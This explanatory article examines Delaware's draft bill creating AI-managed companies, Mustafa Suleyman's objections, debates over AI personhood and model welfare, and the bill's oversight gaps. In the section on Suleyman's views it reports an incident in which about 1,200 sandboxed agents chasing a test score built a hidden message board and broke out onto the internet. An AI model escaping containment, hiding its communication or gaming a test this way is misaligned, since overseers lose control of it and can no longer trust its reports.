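# Mustafa Suleyman's criticism of Delaware's proposal to let AI manage companies

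## What is Delaware proposing, and why does it matter outside the state?

In November 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, called a proposal in Delaware deeply concerning and urged lawmakers to reconsider it. The proposal would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in which software would make the decisions that a human manager makes in an ordinary company. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, had opened an inquiry into the proposal on October 26. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which contains the proposal, is a 36-page draft bill dated June 2 that no legislator has yet introduced.

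### Companies, owners and managers

In law, a company is a person separate from its owners. It can own a van, sign a lease, borrow money and appear in court, all in its own name, and it continues to exist when an owner sells up or dies. An AIC would be a company in this ordinary sense. Under the draft bill, it is "an entity distinct from" its owner that can sue and be sued.

Limited liability builds on that separation. Suppose a woman puts $50,000 into a company that runs a bakery, and the bakery ends up owing $200,000 to its suppliers and to a customer who fell ill. The creditors can take whatever the company has, but not her house or savings, so she loses her $50,000 and they bear the rest of the loss. The usual justification is that far fewer people would put money into risky ventures if each one could ruin them. She is still liable for wrongs she commits herself, and a court can set limited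 liability aside, which lawyers call piercing the veil, if she has abused it, for instance by using the company to commit fraud.

The owner of an AIC would have limited liability too, under conditions specific to the draft bill. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the Wilmington corporate lawyer who was the bill's main drafter, told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware that in this respect the AIC is "like any limited liability company".

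The AIC borrows its vocabulary from the limited liability company, or LLC. In a corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the executives. An LLC is more flexible, and its owners, called members, can run the business themselves or hand it to a manager, who may be one of them, an outsider or another company. The members supply capital and take the profits, while the manager hires staff, spends money and signs contracts.

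An AIC would keep this division of roles, but it would have exactly one member, and its manager would have to be an AI agent. The certificate of formation, the public filing that creates a company, would have to state this.

Under the draft bill, an AI agent would manage the company, but the member would own it, and the company would hold the property and answer in court. The bill gives the software no right to own anything or bring a lawsuit. The bill's definitions do extend "person" to cover an AI agent, but only where the word refers to the manager, apparently so that rules about what a person knows or intends can apply to a program. Some coverage has blurred these roles, including *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web, which described the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity.

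### AI agents and the sandbox

An AI agent carries out tasks, whereas a chatbot answers questions. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that with an agent, "you're asking it to do a job for you". Typically, someone gives the software a goal and access to tools such as an email account or a payment system. It takes in the information it can reach, chooses a step, carries it out, checks the result and repeats the process. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), an explainer for the news site Technical.ly, gives the example of Luna, an agent that makes decisions about stock, prices and daily operations at Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April as an experiment.

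The definition in the Delaware House of Representatives draft is close to this everyday one. An AI agent is a software system that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts to achieve "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". So someone else has to set the goals beforehand. Because the definition excludes only "routine" supervision or intervention, a person could step in occasionally and the software would still fit the definition, though the draft doesn't specify how often is too often.

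The other unfamiliar idea is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lifts certain rules for a firm that wants to try something they forbid or don't address. The firm operates under supervision for a limited time, and the results help lawmakers decide whether to change the rules for everyone. In Delaware, an applicant would list each state law, regulation or licensing requirement from which it wanted relief, and a committee could grant all, some or none of the requests. State criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply, as would federal law, which a state can't waive. Applicants could also still face claims for damages. Nobody seems to know yet which rules are obstacles. Two members of the state's AI Commission, Allan Kyle and Patrick Callahan, told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee what applicants would ask for.

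The draft bill contains a temporary test and a new type of company, each with its own chapter of the Delaware Code. During the test, only an approved applicant that is already a Delaware entity could form an AIC, although the company chapter alone would also let an individual own one. An AIC in the test could offer its service only to counterparties, which the draft defines as entities and not individuals. Under that wording, a shop like Andon Market, which sells to whoever walks in, would not qualify.

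Each participant would have 24 months to complete its trial. The sandbox would last 30 months from its start, and the whole law would lapse 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The company chapter nonetheless reads like permanent law. It gives an AIC "perpetual duration", subject to other state law, and sets detailed rules for taxes, transfers of ownership and the winding up of a dissolved company. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, explained why in June, when she told the AI Commission that the state wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into its ordinary law if agents prove beneficial and responsible.

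### Why Delaware's company law travels

Delaware has about a million residents and, by Quinn's count, nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In July 2025 the governor's office put the Fortune 500 share at "more than 60%". Most companies registered in Delaware have their offices, staff and customers elsewhere. A founder in Texas can form a Delaware company by filing a certificate and paying a registered agent, a local firm that accepts legal papers for the company.

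That choice matters in Texas because American courts follow a rule called the internal affairs doctrine. Wherever a company operates, the law of the state where it was formed governs who may manage it, what the managers owe the owners, how the owners vote and when they may take money out. If Delaware allows software to manage a company, other states' courts would ordinarily treat that as Delaware's decision to make. The doctrine doesn't cover the company's dealings with the outside world, so Texas law would still govern the wages it pays in Texas and, usually, an accident on its premises there.

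The draft bill restates the doctrine for AICs and extends it. Delaware law would govern the company's internal affairs and the member's liability for its debts. It would also govern disputes over the company's contracts, unless a contract provided otherwise, and claims for injury, unless the general principles for choosing between states' laws led to a different result. A business in Ohio that traded with an AIC after receiving the disclosures the draft requires would count as having agreed to bring any dispute only in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court.

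A bystander in Ohio whom the company harmed, by contrast, would not have agreed to anything. An Ohio court might well apply Ohio law to the injury. It is harder to predict whether the court would also respect the Delaware owner's limited liability when Ohio's own statutes don't provide for that kind of company.

The stated purpose of the sandbox is limited access "to the market in this State", so few people outside Delaware might deal with an AIC at first. But the committee in charge could make agreements with federal, foreign and other states' regulators that could let participants operate in other jurisdictions.

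Other states could also copy the idea. Wyoming created the LLC in 1977, and two decades later every state had a version. Several states already recognise businesses that their participants govern through blockchain software, which runs on a shared digital ledger. Quinn singles out Delaware's plan because it would expressly let AI agents serve as managers. If the test succeeded, other legislatures would have a finished statute to copy, from the state whose company law American investors and their lawyers know best.

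### From resolution to draft bill

The proposal began in the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, which the state legislature created by unanimous votes in 2024. The Commission's first listed purpose is to recommend legislative and executive action on AI (Delaware Code, *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission*). Krista Griffith, the state representative who chairs the Commission, sponsored House Joint Resolution 7, which was introduced on June 25, 2025 (Legilist, *HJR 7*, 2025). The resolution directed the Commission to work with the secretary of state on a sandbox for "agentic" AI, the kind that acts on its own decisions.

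Governor Matt Meyer signed the resolution on July 23, 2025. According to the governor's press release, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (Delaware News, 2025), the sandbox program still "requires actual legislation to become reality", and the Commission had until January 2026 to draft it.

Two days after the signing, the Commission approved the plan and chose corporate governance as the first field to explore. According to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, Patibanda-Sanchez told the members that an AI agent might raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's existing rules. She asked whether the state should allow it, and said she had "way more questions than any kind of answer".

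Those questions took longer than the timetable allowed. Griffith sent the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) to the governor and legislature on December 22. The report shows that a subcommittee under Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur, was still working toward a draft, using ideas from a separate group that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed to look into possible structures. The resulting text is dated June 2, 2026, about five months after the deadline, and the line for a sponsor's name is blank.

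The plan drew wider notice in July 2026. Stan's report appeared on July 15, and the same month Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, made the case for the AIC in *Fortune*. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer wrote to Governor Meyer on October 26, asking for documents and warning that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office told reporters it was reviewing the letter. Suleyman's statement followed in November.

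### Where the bill stands

When Quinn reported on November 19, 2026, the proposal was still a draft that no member had introduced. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, had told Spotlight Delaware in June that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. The June text is headed "153rd General Assembly", but the next regular session, which opens in January, belongs to the 154th. A sponsor will therefore have to introduce a new version, and could also change its substance.

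The draft would impose an annual tax of $1,000 on every AIC, and Delaware's constitution requires three-fifths of all members elected to each house to approve a new tax or licence fee. The bill would therefore need the votes of 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators. After enactment, the secretary of state's office would have up to six months to implement it. Under the June text, if the bill became law in mid-2027, the sandbox would open to applicants by the end of that year and the law would expire in mid-2030.

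## What did Mustafa Suleyman say, and what is his argument?

Suleyman expressed deep concern about Delaware's proposal and asked lawmakers to reconsider it. Only this outline of his statement is public, and neither the full text nor an exact date appears to be available. No Delaware official seems to have answered him. No legislator has introduced the bill yet, so he could be asking lawmakers to drop it or only to rewrite it.

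The outline doesn't include Suleyman's reasons for disliking the AIC. Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024, has been writing and speaking about the moral and legal status of AI since at least August 2025. His reasons probably come from the views he has expressed on that subject, but anything more specific about his view of the Delaware text is inference.

### His published views

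In August 2025 Suleyman published an essay on what he calls "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that seem so convincingly to have an inner life that people believe they do. Fortune (2025) gave the early example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google said it had found no evidence of this and later fired him. At this stage Suleyman worried mostly about people who believed AI was conscious. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's CEO of artificial intelligence believes advocating for 'rights, model welfare…'* reported his fear that people would go on to campaign for AI citizenship, which he thought would be "a dangerous turn in AI progress".

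A year later, Suleyman was worried about the machines as well. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), an essay dated September 16, describes today's AI systems as "internally hollow" and argues that they must stay that way. Model welfare is the idea that developers should look after the interests of AI systems in case the systems have any. The essay's main target is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model and is used in training. In it, Anthropic writes that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally, and that the question is open enough to justify caution.

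Suleyman objects that a model trained on such a document will learn to expect that it may be conscious and that people may owe it something. He also finds the reasoning circular because Anthropic teaches Claude to be uncertain about its own moral status, and the company's researchers then treat Claude's expressions of that uncertainty as a hint that it may be conscious. He is right that Claude's remarks about itself are poor evidence if its training shaped them. But a model's denials would be equally poor evidence if a developer had trained it to deny being conscious, so his objection discounts one piece of evidence without settling whether Claude is conscious.

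Suleyman thinks consciousness is very likely biological. Living things have to keep themselves alive, experience probably evolved to help them do it, and a language model has no such drive. He concedes in the essay that the science isn't settled. He was less guarded in a podcast interview, which TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported on December 1. When the host asked whether Microsoft would ever protect its models' feelings as Anthropic does, he replied, "No. Not while I'm around." He treated it as beyond dispute that matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of a model's computation, contains "no physical expression of the pain network".

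Suleyman's views on control matter more for Delaware's proposal than his views on consciousness. He argues in the September essay that controlling an AI more capable than all of humanity would be hard, and that controlling one that believed it had rights might be impossible. To show what agents can already do, he describes an incident in which about 1,200 of them, each supposedly sealed off from the rest, were told to get the highest possible score on a test. They built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke out onto the internet to find information that would help them. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had feelings and rights.

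In Suleyman's own account, however, the agents did all of it for a test score and needed no such belief. The incident is good evidence that agents can be hard to contain, but it doesn't show whether a sense of entitlement would make them harder to contain. An agent managing a company would also have a target to hit, so the incident is relevant to the AIC even if Suleyman is wrong about rights.

He often describes the danger in terms of species. In the essay, he warns of a "synthetic species", and *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in September that unmanaged systems could evolve into a "silicon species" competing with humans. At the start of November, he wrote on X that developers have no right to create a new species of conscious beings, because the eight billion people on Earth have not agreed to the experiment (News Radio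 1450 WILM, *Microsoft AI CEO Warns Against Conscious AI Development*, 2026). Such beings might put their own needs first and compete with people for energy and computing power.

A week after the post, Landymore (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious. In the post, he asks anyone who finds such evidence to disclose it at once so that society can decide what to do. He thinks no such evidence exists today and that developers shouldn't build anything that would produce it.

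Suleyman's alternative is what he calls "humanist superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than people, and Fortune (2025) quotes his definition of the humanist kind as advanced AI that will "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". He leads a Microsoft team, formed in November 2025, that is trying to build it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) describes an interview a month after the launch in which he promised to stop work on any system that "has the potential to run away from us". He has since said that companies across the industry should not create things they cannot control, and that people should not automatically see regulation as bad, according to Gao's *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (2026).

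### From those views to Delaware

Put together, these views suggest the following argument against the AIC:

1. AI systems are not conscious and have no interests of their own, so nobody owes them rights. (Suleyman states this.)
2. People must keep control of AI, which gets harder as AI becomes more capable. (He states this.)
3. Giving AI systems rights or personhood would make them harder still to control. (He states this.)
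4. An AIC would give an AI agent legal personhood, or something close enough to have the same effect. (This is inferred.)
5. The benefits of AICs would not be worth the loss of control. (This is inferred.)
6. Lawmakers should therefore reconsider the proposal. (He states this conclusion.)

The claim that personhood weakens control is hard to apply to Delaware. In the September essay, the harm comes from training. A developer writes moral status into the documents that shape a model, and the model learns to act as if it had that status. A company statute doesn't change how developers train models. To connect the two, Suleyman would have to argue that models also pick up expectations from what society says and does. He may well think so. In the headline of the *Los Angeles Times* report that News Radio 1450 WILM drew on, he warns that if we say AIs deserve rights, an AI could start to believe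 it. Language models do learn from text about AI, so the idea isn't far-fetched, but one state's company law would be a very small part of that text.

He could also argue against the AIC without mentioning personhood. If companies should not create what they cannot control, a legislature should be slow to give control of a company's money and contracts to software that, by definition, works without routine human supervision. This argument applies whether or not the software is conscious, believes that it is, or counts as a person in law. It depends on how much the draft bill's detailed provisions would let the member and the Sandbox Committee see and stop.

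On paper, the manager of an AIC is close to the kind of AI Suleyman wants. He says AI systems should "accomplish goals set by humans", and under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, someone else sets the agent's goals beforehand. The draft's definition of an agent doesn't require it to have motives of its own. If he and the drafters disagree, it is probably about the lack of routine supervision and whether an agent will keep to the goals it was given.

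### Does an AIC make an AI a legal person?

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Under the draft bill, the company has that capacity and the AI agent does not. Suppose an AIC orders $40,000 of packaging and fails to pay. The agent may have chosen the supplier and negotiated the price, but the contract is with the company, so the supplier sues the company and collects from the company's bank account. The company would still owe the money if its member designated a different agent. If the packaging had arrived damaged, the company would have the claim against the supplier.

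The agent could not own the company either. A member must be an individual, which the draft defines as "a living human being", or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. An AIC cannot be a member of another AIC.

However, section 81-102(22) extends the word "person" to an AI agent serving as manager. Read alone, the clause looks like what Suleyman fears.

The next section of the draft, however, shows why the drafters need the word. It presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Suppose an agent has a report in its files that a batch of heaters can catch fire, and sells the batch to a hotel chain anyway. If the hotels sue, the company can't simply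 answer that no human had read the report, or that software can't intend anything.

These presumptions help whoever is suing the company. Courts similarly attribute an employee's knowledge to an ordinary corporation, which has no mind. Being a "person" in this sense gives the agent no rights, not even protection against being switched off, and doesn't make it liable. The company would have to pay for the harm, and in some circumstances the member would too. So the premise that an AIC makes an AI a legal person is, strictly speaking, false for the June text.

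The looser version, that an AIC gives an AI something close to personhood, is harder to dismiss. A manager uses the company's rights every day without owning them, and an AI agent working as a manager could rent premises or hire staff, though always in the company's name. The plan's own supporters have encouraged people to see the AIC as a status for the software. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented it that way in their title, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, and Stan adopted the same reading the next day.

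Another worry is that the word "person" might lead to broader rights. Lawmakers first treated corporations as persons largely for convenience, so that a group could hold property and go to court under one name. American corporations now also have constitutional rights, including the right to spend money on political speech, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United* in 2010. An AIC might claim that right too, and the agent managing it might then decide what to say. The right would belong to the company, not the agent, and the draft's definition is narrow. Still, someone can find this prospect alarming without believing that the software is conscious or thinks it is.

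### The case for giving AI systems legal status

Some people think that AI systems may be owed legal protection. As examples of this "growing chorus", Suleyman cites the AI Rights Institute and *Could AI Be Conscious?*, an article that William MacAskill and Lucius Caviola wrote for *The Guardian* in July 2026. The usual argument is that if there is a real chance that a system can suffer, people should take precautions, particularly those with little downside. Anthropic, for example, interviewed one of its older models, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences on retirement, then gave it a blog because it had asked to go on publishing its reflections. TechSpot reported that in October 2026 the company also banned users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. These measures fall far short of legal personhood, but Suleyman argues that even they have a significant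 downside, because they teach a model that it has claims on people.

Other advocates of AI rights appeal to human safety. Battelle (2026), in *On Suleyman's Conjecture*, sides with Suleyman but sets out the opposing view that a truly intelligent AI is a new kind of life form, and that refusing it rights may push it into a confrontation that humans would lose. The inference from intelligence to life is weak, since a system could be extremely capable and feel nothing, but the prediction of conflict doesn't depend on it. Suleyman expects that recognising AI systems would make them harder to control, while his opponents expect the same result from refusing to recognise them. Neither side has much evidence so far about how a very capable system would respond to either treatment.

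A more practical argument for legal status doesn't depend on what AI systems might feel. Anyone can copy software, alter it and restart it under another name, so a business cheated by an AI agent may struggle to identify the agent. Even if it succeeds, the agent has nothing to pay with. A registered legal identity with money behind it would give the business someone to sue. It might also deter the agent from cheating, since a fine that used up its working capital would hinder whatever goal it was pursuing.

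The draft bill meets part of this need by registering the company. An AIC would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or its initials in its name, keep a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware, and hold at least as much capital as the secretary of state requires. A person can support these requirements and still agree with Suleyman that the software has no inner experience.

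His September essay largely rules out this kind of reasoning, because it calls consciousness "the foundation of our ethical, legal, and political systems". Company law is a counterexample, since a company feels nothing yet can own a building and enforce a lease, and few people think this weakens the rights of human beings. His August 2025 description of consciousness as "a foundation of human rights" is easier to defend. It gives a reason not to grant human rights to software, but no reason to object to an AIC, which wouldn't grant software any human rights.

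### Microsoft's own interest

Microsoft sells businesses tools for building AI agents, and Suleyman is keen on agents. According to Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets 'Humanist Superintelligence' Red Lines*, which summarizes a Bloomberg interview, in late 2025 he expected autonomous assistants to become reliably useful within six to 18 months and thought agents might handle the next year's holiday shopping. So he doesn't object to software that acts and spends on somebody's behalf. A law that let agents manage companies would presumably increase demand for Microsoft's products, so his criticism of Delaware looks, if anything, slightly against the company's interest.

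His position has other commercial advantages. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to limit how large a model Microsoft could train for itself. After the two companies renegotiated it, Microsoft set out to catch up in what Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) called "an expensive and crowded race". A late starter can gain by presenting itself as the safe choice and a rival such as Anthropic as reckless. If the law ever recognised that AI systems have interests, developers might also lose some of their freedom to copy, sell and delete them.

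Opposing AI rights is therefore convenient for Microsoft, but that doesn't show that Suleyman is insincere, and it has no bearing on whether he is right about the AIC. He was already warning against AI rights in August 2025, about ten months before the date on the draft bill, so he can't have devised the argument to fight the bill.

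## What would the AI do in such a company, and what would people still do?

The draft bill doesn't require a person to take part in any of an AIC's daily decisions, but the owner would have to found the company, fund it, choose the software, decide whether to sue anyone, and close the business down. Some press coverage understates the owner's role. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes an entity "with no human in charge", which is accurate only for daily decisions.

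An AIC could also have a hundred human employees who take their instructions from software. Luna, the agent at the San Francisco shop, hires staff, according to Quinn.

The Delaware House of Representatives draft divides the main tasks between the AI agent, which is the manager, and the member, which is the sole owner. The operating agreement in the table is the company's internal rulebook.

| Task | Who does it | Section of the draft |
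|---|---|---|
| Form the company and sign its public filings | Member | 81-111, 81-201 |
| Supply the capital and top it up when necessary | Member | 81-402 |
| Choose the AI agent and change its abilities or training | Member | 81-102(15), 81-205 |
| Run the business and make contracts | AI agent | 81-301 |
| Obey the operating agreement | Both | 81-206, 81-301 |
| Document actions in a signed record | Each for its own actions | 81-301, 81-404 |
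| Decide to pay money out to the owner | Either | 81-406 |
| Start a lawsuit in the company's name | Member | 81-702 |
| Run the business when there is no AI agent | Member | 81-301 |
| Wind up the company | Member | 81-602 |

### Setting up the company

Suppose a Delaware LLC sells coffee machines to offices and wants an AI agent to run a separate business supplying the beans. Once the Sandbox Committee approves the plan, the LLC files a certificate of formation. The certificate names the new company and its member, gives details of the company's registered office and registered agent, states that an AI agent manages and conducts the business, and includes a statement of purpose. It "may not include other information", so the public could learn from it that an AI agent runs the new company, but not which agent or who made it.

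The member has to sign the certificate, and whoever signs affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. The draft lets an agent sign for the member without specifying whether software could be that agent, but the authority would still come from the member. So an AI agent could not start an AIC on its own initiative. Patibanda-Sanchez thinks it probably could not start an LLC that way either.

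The statement of purpose must describe the business in reasonable detail. An ordinary Delaware corporation can give its purpose as any lawful activity, but an AIC has the power to act only within its statement. If the coffee company's agent noticed that its customers also needed printer paper, it could not start selling paper until the member amended the certificate. During the test, the new activity would also have to fit the application that the committee had approved.

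Banking is the only lawful line of business the draft rules out. "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company," Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware. Asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough", then added that he didn't believe a company would do this in the real world. The Sandbox Committee could turn down such an application, and Delaware can't waive the federal licence that a nuclear plant needs.

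The LLC's operating agreement has to summarize how the agent is built, what it can do and how it was trained. The LLC can change any of these without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct. If the coffee company's summary described "a language model with access to email and a payment account", the LLC could switch to a newer model without an amendment, but it would need one if the summary named the model. So a member that expects frequent software updates has a reason to keep the summary vague.

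In an LLC with several owners, the operating agreement protects them from one another. The member of an AIC would in effect be making an agreement with a company it owned, and it could amend the terms at any time. The agreement also binds the AI agent, even if the agent hasn't signed it, but only the company and the member can enforce it. Software won't follow a contract just because a statute says it is bound, so someone would have to build the terms into its instructions or controls. The draft doesn't explain how to do this or who should check the result.

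Finally, the member designates the agent as manager. The company chapter doesn't require the agent to pass an examination or hold a licence. It also doesn't require the member to own or build the agent, so the LLC could presumably rent one from a developer.

### Running the business

The AI agent in the coffee company would choose the roasters, set prices, take orders, hire drivers and pay the bills. The draft gives the manager legal authority to act for the company, so the contracts it makes within that authority bind the company. Owning the coffee company would not by itself allow the LLC to sign a supply contract for it.

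Suppose the operating agreement caps each order at $10,000, and the agent orders $25,000 of beans from a roaster that has never seen the agreement. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a podcast episode from The Innovation Attorney, argues that the company would probably still have to honour the order. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business can't escape a contract because of an internal limit that the other side had no way of knowing about. The draft is consistent with this reading, since it treats outsiders as knowing the operating agreement's terms only if someone has given them a copy.

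The draft treats people who deal with an AIC as knowing what is in its public filings, including the statement of purpose. If a coffee company's agent bought a racehorse, the company could argue that the seller should have known the purchase was beyond the company's powers. The same episode opens by claiming that a contract would bind an AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove the agent had authority, but the draft contains no such condition.

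The agent may also decide when to pay profits to the member, as long as the company would still be adequately capitalized afterwards. If the coffee company had $20,000 to spare, the agent could send it to the LLC or spend it on a van. The member could also order the payment.

In return for this freedom, the manager must document "any action" it takes in a signed record. A signature here can be an electronic symbol or process attached to the record, so software can produce one. But the draft doesn't define "action". An agent might read hundreds of emails and compare thousands of prices in a day, and it is unclear whether it must record each step or only the resulting order. The manager also doesn't have to give reasons, so the record could show that the agent dropped a roaster on March 3 without showing why.

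The sandbox chapter partly makes up for this. It defines records to include everything an AI agent receives as input or creates as output, and requires participants to keep business records about the test for at least two years after leaving it. An investigator might therefore be able to reconstruct what information the agent had when it dropped the roaster, though working out why it did so could still be difficult.

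Supporters have described some of the AI's powers too broadly, including its power to bring lawsuits. Zeberkiewicz said that AI agents could file and defend them, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". But under the June text, only the member may start and maintain an action to enforce the company's rights. If an office refused to pay the coffee company's $6,000 bill, the agent could send reminders and negotiate, but the LLC would have to decide whether to go to court. The draft doesn't reserve the defence of a lawsuit to the member, so the agent could presumably hire a lawyer and settle a claim against the company.

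### Would a person have to approve anything?

The draft does not require a person to review the agent's decisions as it makes them. The member can see every record the company keeps, but under the draft it does not have to check them regularly. The draft defines an AI agent partly by its lack of routine supervision, so if Suleyman objects to software running a business without such supervision, his objection applies to the draft.

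It is unclear whether the draft would let a cautious owner require human approval in the operating agreement, for example for purchases above $10,000. The manager has to obey the agreement, which suggests that the agreement can limit what the manager does. But the agreement may not vary any provision of section 81-301, which puts the AI agent in charge. Software that needed permission for most of its actions might also no longer count as an AI agent, which the company must have.

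A rule that a person must approve a few large transactions would probably be compatible with both provisions, but a rule that a person must approve every order probably would not. A fixed spending limit is safer because it restrains the agent without returning any decision to a person, though the company would still need software or staff to enforce it.

The Sandbox Committee could decide what the AI does and what people still do during the test. It may attach conditions when it approves an applicant, and the company chapter is subject to the sandbox chapter, so the committee could presumably require a person to approve certain decisions. It must also judge whether an applicant has a sufficient plan to monitor the test, although the draft doesn't require a person to do the monitoring.

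Norm Ai, Nay's company, leads the partnership that is developing the AIC framework with Delaware. According to The Innovation Attorney, Norm Ai's own compliance model uses a second AI system to check each action against the company's limits, and lawyers review the more important transactions. An AIC that adopted this model would have more human oversight than the June text requires, since an AIC could comply with the company chapter without any lawyers reviewing its transactions.

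### Replacing the agent and closing the company

The draft implies that the member can replace the agent, because it defines the manager as the AI agent that the member has designated, but no clause expressly allows the member to dismiss one. The member can also retrain the agent or amend the operating agreement that it must follow. So if the coffee company's agent kept buying beans that customers disliked, the member would have several ways to stop it, even without a general power to overrule a single decision.

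If the company has no manager, the member must run the business itself and designate a new AI agent within 30 days. This is the only period in the company's working life when the draft puts people in charge of daily business. After 30 continuous days without an agent, a creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company, even if people are still running it. The court could instead order a milder remedy.

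The rule depends on the owner having people who can take over at short notice. At the coffee company, they might inherit supplier arrangements that no person had negotiated and several hundred open orders. The company chapter doesn't require the member to keep anyone ready, but a sandbox applicant must describe how it would wind down the test and promptly stop the agent from doing anything unauthorized.

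The member can dissolve the company whenever it likes. It must then collect the company's assets, pay its debts, settle its remaining affairs and take whatever is left. The company can keep trading for a reasonable time if that gets a better price for its assets. It can also write to known creditors and give them at least 120 days to make claims. The AI agent could help with all of this, but the member is responsible for it and files a certificate of cancellation at the end.

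An AIC could not lawfully stay in business without an owner. If the LLC that owned the coffee company dissolved or went bankrupt, it would automatically stop being its member, and the coffee company would dissolve too. That rules out one of the more worrying possibilities, an ownerless company run indefinitely by software.

But after the company is legally dissolved, the agent could in practice go on ordering beans until somebody stepped in. When there is no member, the last member's legal representative "may" wind up the company, and the Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of its assets. The company chapter doesn't require the representative or the court to act.

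### Does an AIC need only one human?

The draft limits an AIC to one member, but this restricts the number of owners and does not determine how many people the company needs. A TechRadar report from November, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026), nevertheless says in its headline that the business would need "only a single human".

During the test, the member could not be a human, because only Delaware entities may apply. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the member could be "a person or an entity", and TechSpot repeated this in October, but that is true only if the company chapter is read alone.

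An applicant must be formed in Delaware and be one of the four kinds of entity that can own an AIC, which excludes general partnerships, for example. Spotlight Delaware's report that any entity formed in Delaware could apply was therefore slightly too broad. A business from another state could qualify by setting up a Delaware LLC to apply.

Individuals would still represent the owner. Each application must name one as the point of contact with the regulators. There must also be a "member representative", an individual who can act for the member and whose details go to the registered agent. If a supplier sued the coffee company and served the registered agent, that firm would have to forward the papers to both the company and this representative. Someone connected with the owner should therefore hear about the lawsuit even if the AI agent ignored it.

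The draft doesn't prohibit one person from filling both posts, so the owner's side might need only one person. The registered agent needs a human officer or manager at its own office, but that person works for a different firm. None of these people has to supervise the AI agent or understand how it works.

Under the draft, an AI-managed company could also own another indirectly. The draft bans one AIC from owning another, but an AIC could own an ordinary LLC that becomes the member of a second AIC. During the test, the Sandbox Committee could refuse to approve such an arrangement.

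### Who has to look after the company's interests?

The people who run a company normally owe it two fiduciary duties. The book *Litigating Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2022) explains that the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests first. A manager breaks this duty if he buys supplies from his brother at an inflated price. The duty of care requires him to make decisions carefully, for instance by reading a contract before signing it. In *Feeley v. Nhaocg, LLC* (2012), the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that the state's LLC statute contemplates that managers owe these duties by default.

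Under the chapter, the member of an AIC owes both duties and the manager owes neither. The AI agent only has to follow the operating agreement and the chapter, including the rule about records. This is odd, because the sole owner of a solvent company can usually run it for their own benefit. The drafters presumably wanted a human or a conventional company to carry the responsibility a human manager would have had.

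The duty of care could require the member to monitor the AI to some extent. Company directors in Delaware already have a similar obligation under the *Caremark* cases, which an essay on longform.social summarizes. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and respond to warning signs, and they are liable only if they knowingly disregard this obligation. Courts treat it as part of the duty of loyalty, not the duty of care. If a court applied the same standard to the coffee company, the LLC would need some way of learning that customers were complaining, but it would not have to read every order.

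Enforcing the member's duties would be awkward. The member owes them to the company, but only the member can sue in the company's name, so the LLC would have to sue itself. A receiver or bankruptcy trustee might be able to bring the claim after a collapse. The member could also use the operating agreement to reduce its duties, because the draft only bars the agreement from excusing bad faith, intentional misconduct and willful lawbreaking. Still, a member that breaches its duties loses its right to have the company cover the resulting costs.

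Section 81-105 might supply the duties that the chapter doesn't give the AI. It supplements the chapter with general principles of law and equity wherever they are consistent with it. The draft calls the manager an agent of the company, and agents ordinarily owe loyalty and care to whoever they act for. The draft also presumes that the AI agent intends what it does, so a court could hardly object that software can't breach a duty.

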